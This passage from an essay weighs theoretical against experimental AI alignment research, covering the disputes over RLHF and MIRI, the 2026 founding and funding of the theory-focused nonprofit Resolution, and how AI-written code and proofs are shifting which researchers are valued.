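Wentworth thinks the pragmatic researchers achieved little that matters, while Ngo thinks they achieved a great deal, much of which made AI more powerful. In *What just happened?* Ngo argues that the field set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities but advanced capabilities faster. He writes that researchers could always imagine some future in which their work helped, and that they favoured the arguments that led towards "money and prestige and proximity to power".

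RLHF is a good test of all these positions because it is the experimenters' most famous success. It supports their claim that experiments give useful feedback, since researchers developed a working method by trying things on real agents. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

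Critics of RLHF doubt that it will work where people can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Few of them denied that it would work on systems whose output people can judge. The researchers who developed RLHF knew about this problem. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a form of scalable oversight, meaning a way to supervise an AI on work too difficult for a person to check unaided, and they justified RLHF as a first step. According to Ngo, the next step more or less never came, and Anthropic instead had AI do more and more of the judging.

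Ngo's account, if right, fits Wentworth's picture quite well, since the tractable part flourished and the hard part languished. But it does not show that anyone shied away from the hard part, which may have languished simply because it was difficult, while the easy part had customers.

Ngo's own charge depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. One of ChatGPT's direct ancestors was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Several researchers who cared about alignment had joined that project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

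Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo disagrees, citing InstructGPT, an earlier model that OpenAI trained with human feedback. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo takes the larger model to have been trained on examples of good answers, which would make this a direct test of Christiano's claim. But the sentence he quotes from OpenAI names only GPT-3. If that means the original model, the result can't show whether the improvement came from human feedback or from training on examples. In either case, the labellers' preferences don't measure how many people would have used the product.

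Still, it is hard to believe that RLHF contributed nothing, when all three leading companies used it to turn language models into assistants. Christiano also argues that holding it back would only have delayed the progress, and that people would have underestimated AI for longer, then caught up more suddenly and dangerously. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that some other ingredient would keep the overall pace down. Once people have defended speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding in this way, little is left to slow AI down. This reply is strong against the field as a whole but weaker against any one researcher, who may have defended speeding up only one of these.

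Ngo is less convincing when he questions other researchers' sincerity. Some researchers had argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, and then used reinforcement learning to finish training the models. Ngo considers this significant evidence that they did not mean what they said. But someone could consistently fear an agent trained from scratch by trial and error, and accept a little of the same training on top of a model that had learned from human writing.

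Ngo's evidence about himself is better. He admits that he joined OpenAI in large part for prestige and closeness to power. When he reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. This shows that such motives influenced at least one person, though perhaps one unusually concerned with prestige.

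Ngo makes a separate complaint about grants. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and almost $10 million to university groups, compared with $3.75 million to MIRI. One of Daniel Dewey's reasons that year for not giving MIRI more was that agent foundations had "not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo saw this as deferring to the taste of people who did not yet take the danger seriously. He leaves out that the funder's reviewers had read MIRI's proofs the year before and mostly found them unimpressive. Still, Dewey's reason was about reputation, and it was partly self-fulfilling, because a small field that gets little money has less chance to do work that might earn respect.

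### Replies to Ngo

Wei Dai, whose early work on decision theory Ngo admires, thought Ngo was too kind to the theorists. MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been funding that plan. Ngo asked how he knew MIRI still had the plan by then. Dai's evidence was a plan stated in about 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and a former MIRI researcher's statement that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious attempt at AGI.

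Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully", because MIRI would not have built anything until it understood agency. This is a fair point about the harm the two camps did, but it doesn't restore the theorists' reputation for judgement, which Dai was criticizing. Seeing a danger early is some evidence of insight, but only weak evidence of knowing what to do about it.

Other readers defended the companies. One thought that Anthropic had done better alignment work than whichever company would have taken its place, and had the impression that "not much has come out of agent foundations". Another said that technical safety research had become surprisingly good in the past two or three years. When asked for examples, this reader named several mathematical approaches to learning, games and agents. Ngo pointed out that none of them required working on language models and at least two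 counted as agent foundations. He won that exchange, though partly because agent foundations is so loosely defined that its supporters can count a lot of work as part of it.

Ngo had more trouble saying what discovery about agency would help people align AI without also helping them build it. One reader noted that expected utility theory arguably gave reinforcement learning its idea of reward. MIRI had kept its research secret after 2018 because of the same worry. Ngo believes theory favours alignment far more than experiments do, but admitted he still had to explain why. Until he does, his main complaint against RLHF could also apply to a successful theory.

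One reply came from an early contributor whom the paper on cooperation through Löb's theorem cites for its main result. This person saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI that companies were building, and called agent foundations "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. Although few people had a better claim to share in theory's prestige, the contributor left it to others to decide whether the field deserved money or prestige.

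### Which disagreements are about facts

Evidence could settle some of these disputes, at least in principle. OpenAI could compare models trained with and without human feedback, which would show how much the method added, though not how many users it won. Former MIRI employees know whether the organization was still trying to build AGI in 2016. Theorists can publish predictions about language models and see whether they come true. People's motives in 2018 are also a matter of fact, but the people themselves may no longer know what those motives were.

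The largest disagreement is about how hard alignment is. It has widened, and evidence from current models can settle only part of it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. The Transformer article argues that this optimism is premature. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the person-years involved and judges alignment harder than developing steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme, with perhaps 10% to 20% of the work done.

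If the optimists are right, experiments on successive models may be enough, and the field was right to turn to people who could run them. If alignment is very hard, Wentworth's complaint is much stronger. Even then, the field would not necessarily have been right to keep giving mathematicians the highest standing, because Soares and Yudkowsky think the problem is about as hard as anyone does, and they let their own mathematicians go. The case for theory holds only if alignment is too hard for experiments alone but still easy enough for a small number of theorists to solve in time.

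One commenter replying to Gietelink Oldenziel avoided much of this difficulty by considering only where an additional researcher would do the most good. The commenter argued that practical research was valuable but had plenty of people, while theory had few, and that the prospects were poor without progress on theory. Someone who accepted this could send the next gifted mathematician to work on agency and still think the experimenters had earned most of the respect they had gained.

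## Agent foundations regains money in 2026 as AI takes over coding

In June 2026 a group of researchers launched Sequent, a nonprofit later renamed Resolution, to bring more people into alignment theory. It aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, a larger scale than any alignment theorists had tried before. Some of the founders came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and others from Timaeus, a research group that applies pure mathematics to neural networks.

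Its leader was Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI on RLHF and debate between AIs. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The Institute's team had already funded other people's research through its Alignment Project, which made 60 grants in its first round. UK AISI put the total funding at £27 million.

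### Theory as a filter

In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that the AI companies' experiments were unlikely to provide good grounds for confidence before a company trained a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A model may behave well in tests but badly on long tasks in the world, and the companies' methods give little warning of when they will fail. Resolution wanted principled reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over. This challenged the weakest premise in Andy Jones's 2021 appeal, that remedies found on today's models will work on much stronger ones.

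One source of such reasons might be a better science of deep learning. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe which of many possible solutions a learning system will settle on. For each family of similar solutions, the theory gives a score that is roughly

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error of the best solution in the family, and λ measures the family's complexity. The learner favours the family with the lowest F. Suppose a crude rule has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, while a more accurate rule has L = 0.49 and λ = 40. The crude rule wins until the learner has seen about 31,000 examples, and then the accurate one takes over.

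A researcher who could predict such a switch would know when to intervene in training. However, the formula describes an idealised learner, and companies train their networks by a different procedure, so it applies to them only approximately. It also does not specify what behaviour to aim for. Resolution hoped that methods like debate would do that, and that learning theory would show whether ordinary training can ever reach the honest strategies that make debate safe.

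Resolution also hoped to prove asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. It planned to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then try to bring actual training closer to those assumptions. It did not expect to prove one for real neural networks.

Resolution's most distinctive argument was that automation made theory more useful. AI agents could by then run experiments and do serious mathematics, so a small staff could pursue far more ideas than it could properly judge. Resolution wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and thought theory would help to sort the ideas.

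If agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 would help, and an experiment passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, then 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones pass. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones pass both. This large improvement depends on that independence, because a theorist and an experimenter who share a wrong assumption about what a dangerous AI would do will approve the same bad ideas. Resolution accepted that its theorems would cover only toy cases, so an experiment could still add confidence after a formal proof.

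In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein defended theory by arguing that no amount of testing would be enough. Resolution took much the same position and added that there would soon be more test results than anyone could interpret.

### The theorists MIRI let go

Resolution then set up an agent foundations team with Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Garrabrant was the lead author of *Logical Induction*, and he and Demski had worked on MIRI's theory team until MIRI closed it in 2024. Demski, who had asked LessWrong readers for monthly donations two years earlier, now had a well-funded employer.

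In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the new team means to continue in the spirit of the old one. Its first projects are about what concepts are, when trust is justified, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen writes that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, but AI developers can't. He wants theory that would let AI developers ask sharper questions about an AI that has kept learning, rewritten itself and dealt with other agents. He also recommends curiosity as a motive, because he thinks researchers without it easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve.

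Gillen wrote that his team's work, like most AI safety work in his opinion, "is unlikely to be very useful if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is developed soon." He generally prioritizes efforts to delay or stop the AI race over technical research, a view close to the one MIRI's leaders held when they let their theorists go.

This fits poorly with the rest of the organisation, whose founders started it because they thought superintelligence might be a few years away. It is still a sensible use of part of a large budget, because the work will have continued if progress is slower than the founders fear or governments slow it down. Gillen was unsure how much AI would speed up his team's research, and worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable. He asked readers not to treat the team's arrival as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

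### $160 million and $500,000

Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution says the process took six weeks from the first conversation. In 2016 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had twelve technical readers assess MIRI's papers before giving MIRI $500,000 for a year.

The new grant is 320 times the old one, but that ratio is a poor measure of support for agent foundations. MIRI's money went to an organisation whose main research was mathematics. Resolution's also pays for graphics chips to run small and medium-sized experiments, access to commercial AI models, engineers, and a small budget for grants to others. Resolution lists agent foundations as one part of game theory, and its other research interests include learning theory and methods of supervising AI.

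Resolution's announcement does not divide the money by team. If the base grant were split by headcount, five people out of 40 to 80 would account for about $7 million to $13.5 million. The true figure is probably lower, since people who work with pen and paper need little computing power. Even so, it would be a large sum for a field that its best-known employer had given up on two years earlier.

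Donations had also grown, and Resolution expected them to grow further, with money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's IPO. When a field's funding grows this fast, almost every kind of research in it can get more money without gaining prestige.

Resolution is built around theory, but its pay for engineers shows that it expects to compete with the AI companies for good ones. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a research engineering job there that pays between $236,000 and $930,000 a year for in-person work, depending on seniority. An undated notice on the Effective Altruism site offers $150,000 to $400,000 for a theoretical post at the Alignment Research Center. The two notices come from different employers and may be years apart, so they can't show that engineers earn more than theorists of the same rank.

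### When code becomes cheap

Some people think AI will undo the engineers' rise. They argue that if an agent can write working code for a few dollars, the scarce skill becomes knowing which program is worth writing. Africa (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument for alignment in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, an essay published in March. He thinks five things determine how soon AI can take over a task: how easily someone can check the result, how clearly the task is specified, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task draws on. He uses these to sort research into four kinds of work.

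| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for flattery by chatbots | Continued progress, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain, with no sudden change within 18 months |
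| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to go |

Africa wrote that three of the five research agendas he considered lacked precise questions, so more people to run experiments would not have solved their main problem. He wanted funders to stop paying for implementation and to back researchers with good taste. Muehlhauser had described much the same scarce skill in 2013, when he said people were bad at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something. Africa's argument is stronger because he also gave a reason why the skill should become more valuable now.

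He drew on evidence from inside UK AISI, whose alignment team went on to help found Resolution, so his essay and Resolution's plan are hardly independent opinions. He also had a stake in the question, since he described strategic judgement as his own team's core function, and people often expect their own job to be the last that machines learn to do.

The evidence about routine work is better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when they watched training runs for problems,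 but only 25% when they wrote the code that runs a finished model for its users.

EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement could come from people learning which ones to keep for themselves. The figures still leave little doubt that routine research work was taking less human effort, though it was some way from the nearly full automation that Africa expected by March 2027 at the latest.

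The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months with the best agents. In February 2025, Rohin Shah had called people his team's biggest bottleneck by far, and it is hard to imagine a research manager making that trade then.

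OpenAI's interviews with its researchers partly support the idea that judgement was becoming the scarce skill. The researchers complained that agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher said they had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. Judgement may therefore be scarce for only a few years, which makes it a weak basis for ranking whole kinds of researcher.

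OpenAI's charts also showed that lines of code per contributor had risen roughly eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing, as the LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. If a lack of code had been holding back experiments, eight times as much code should have produced many more of them. Researchers may have been short of good questions, as Africa would expect, but they may equally have been short of chips or of time to check the agents' work. If chips are the limit, making code easier to produce makes chips more valuable but doesn't particularly help theorists.

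### Proofs become cheap as well

The argument that AI coding favours mathematicians is much weaker now that AI can also produce proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results by an internal model, along with an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. It implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient program can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods.

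Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Africa had guessed that automation of well-defined mathematics would lag automation of experiments by 6 to 12 months. By the autumn that looked doubtful, because AI was settling questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, while OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. The two records are not directly comparable, because the successes released in October were selected from a much larger number of attempts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from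 OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that it had solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%, though these were problems that people had left open.

Mathematics does unusually well on the first item in Africa's list because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. Checking still took some effort in October. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

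How this affects mathematicians depends on which part of mathematics they are good at. Someone who excels at proving clearly stated theorems is now in much the same position as a programmer who excels at writing clearly specified code. The olympiad stars whom Yudkowsky once wanted are probably more exposed to automation than most, because olympiads test people on problems that someone else has stated. A mathematician who is good at finding definitions can now use AI to discover in an afternoon whether a definition is fruitful. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and agent foundations consists largely of that work.

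Automated proof tools would have answered only some of the criticisms in the 2016 reviews of MIRI's work. A proof checker would have caught the gaps in "Asymptotic Convergence", and an agent could probably have repaired them. But neither would have satisfied the reviewer who saw no use for the theorems in "Inductive Coherence". Alpöge did not have this problem because mathematicians already wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No one has stated a goal for a theory of agency that is as widely agreed on.

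### Engineers have taste too

Employers told MATS Research in interviews in late 2025 that senior engineers got far more out of coding agents than junior ones did. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is badly designed and tells it what to fix. Junior engineers often accept whatever the agent produces, until the program is so tangled that somebody has to rewrite it. So if good judgement becomes scarce, theorists have no special claim to it, because senior engineers already have one kind.

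Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives some idea of what agents still get wrong. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had open-source maintainers write the marking criteria, which cover design and thoroughness as well as whether the code works. The best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Code that fails an essential requirement scores zero, but other code can earn partial credit, so 45.5% is not the share of changes that maintainers would have accepted. Jones had relied on similar judges in 2021, when he asked whether a programmer could get a change into a major library. An agent can now write the change, but it often misreads what the user wanted or overlooks what will happen to the code later.

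That gap has been closing quickly. In June, the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest part of this benchmark's first version, according to Anthropic co-founder Clark in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Before the issue went out, he added that a newer model had reached about 30%.

For now, a senior engineer's job seems to be moving from writing code to approving it. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The decision may have taken the engineer only a minute, but someone who couldn't have fixed the pipeline would have had trouble making it.

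Junior engineers have the most to lose. The employers whom MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and Africa would already have stopped hiring mainly for it. Resolution does not plan to recruit researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, though it admits that this may hurt their prospects and calls that effect unwelcome. Fellowships are probably producing more graduates than the field can employ. Gillen's team hopes to take interns and junior researchers later, but this would create only a handful of places in an unusual specialism.

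Engineers and researchers have generally acquired their judgement by doing years of routine work and seeing what went wrong. If agents do that work, juniors will also need another way to learn, and nobody in these interviews seems to have found one. But juniors with good ideas can now test them without waiting for an engineer to build the experiment. Ziegler, who in 2018 mostly built what OpenAI's research scientists had thought of, might today have started with his own ideas.

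Employers' forecasts deserve only moderate trust. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, the new report's author replied that MATS had not formally checked. He thought the earlier report's types of researcher were still sound, but that laboratories increasingly wanted people who could both start new lines of research and carry them out quickly. This profile differs from both the pure theorist of 2013 and the engineer of 2021.

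### Whether esteem followed the money

Irving's career is some of the best evidence that theory's standing has risen. He made his name partly in experimental work, was chief scientist of a government institute, and could presumably have had a senior job at any AI company, but he chose to start an organisation devoted largely to theory. Soares made a comparable choice in 2014, when he left Google for MIRI. However, Irving had been interested in the theory of debate for years, and founding an organisation also brings considerable authority, so he may have made this choice without changing his mind about anything.

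Even when it addresses prospective theorists, Resolution relies heavily on what its founders have done with real models. It expects its leaders' scientific reputations to attract people, and it mentions Irving's part in RLHF and in building DeepMind's first large language models before his contributions to theory. It recommends Murfet's research agenda as one of the few that connect pure theory to models with billions of parameters. In 2017 MIRI similarly needed an admirer with standing in machine learning before Open Philanthropy would give it a much larger grant.

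Clark welcomed Resolution and wrote that groups like it improve the chances of a good outcome, although the new organisation had called most of the AI companies' methods "essentially reactive". The praise came from a prominent person at Anthropic, which mostly does experiments, but praise in a newsletter commits him to very little, and he was praising the organisation's independence as well as its research.

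Other signs mostly reflect demand. Resolution has advertised a post for a philosopher, titled *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. At OpenAI, work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area the company tracked. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. People who change teams by choice show something about what they admire, but OpenAI did not count them separately or distinguish theorists from experimenters.

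No one seems to have repeated the 2024 survey in which alignment researchers ranked theory last, so there is no direct measure of whether opinion has shifted since the grant. Resolution's recruitment may be a better test. Resolution pays much more than nonprofits and universities but says it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff, so an experienced experimenter who leaves one of those companies to work on theory in Berkeley will probably give up a lot of money. Part of the $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring.
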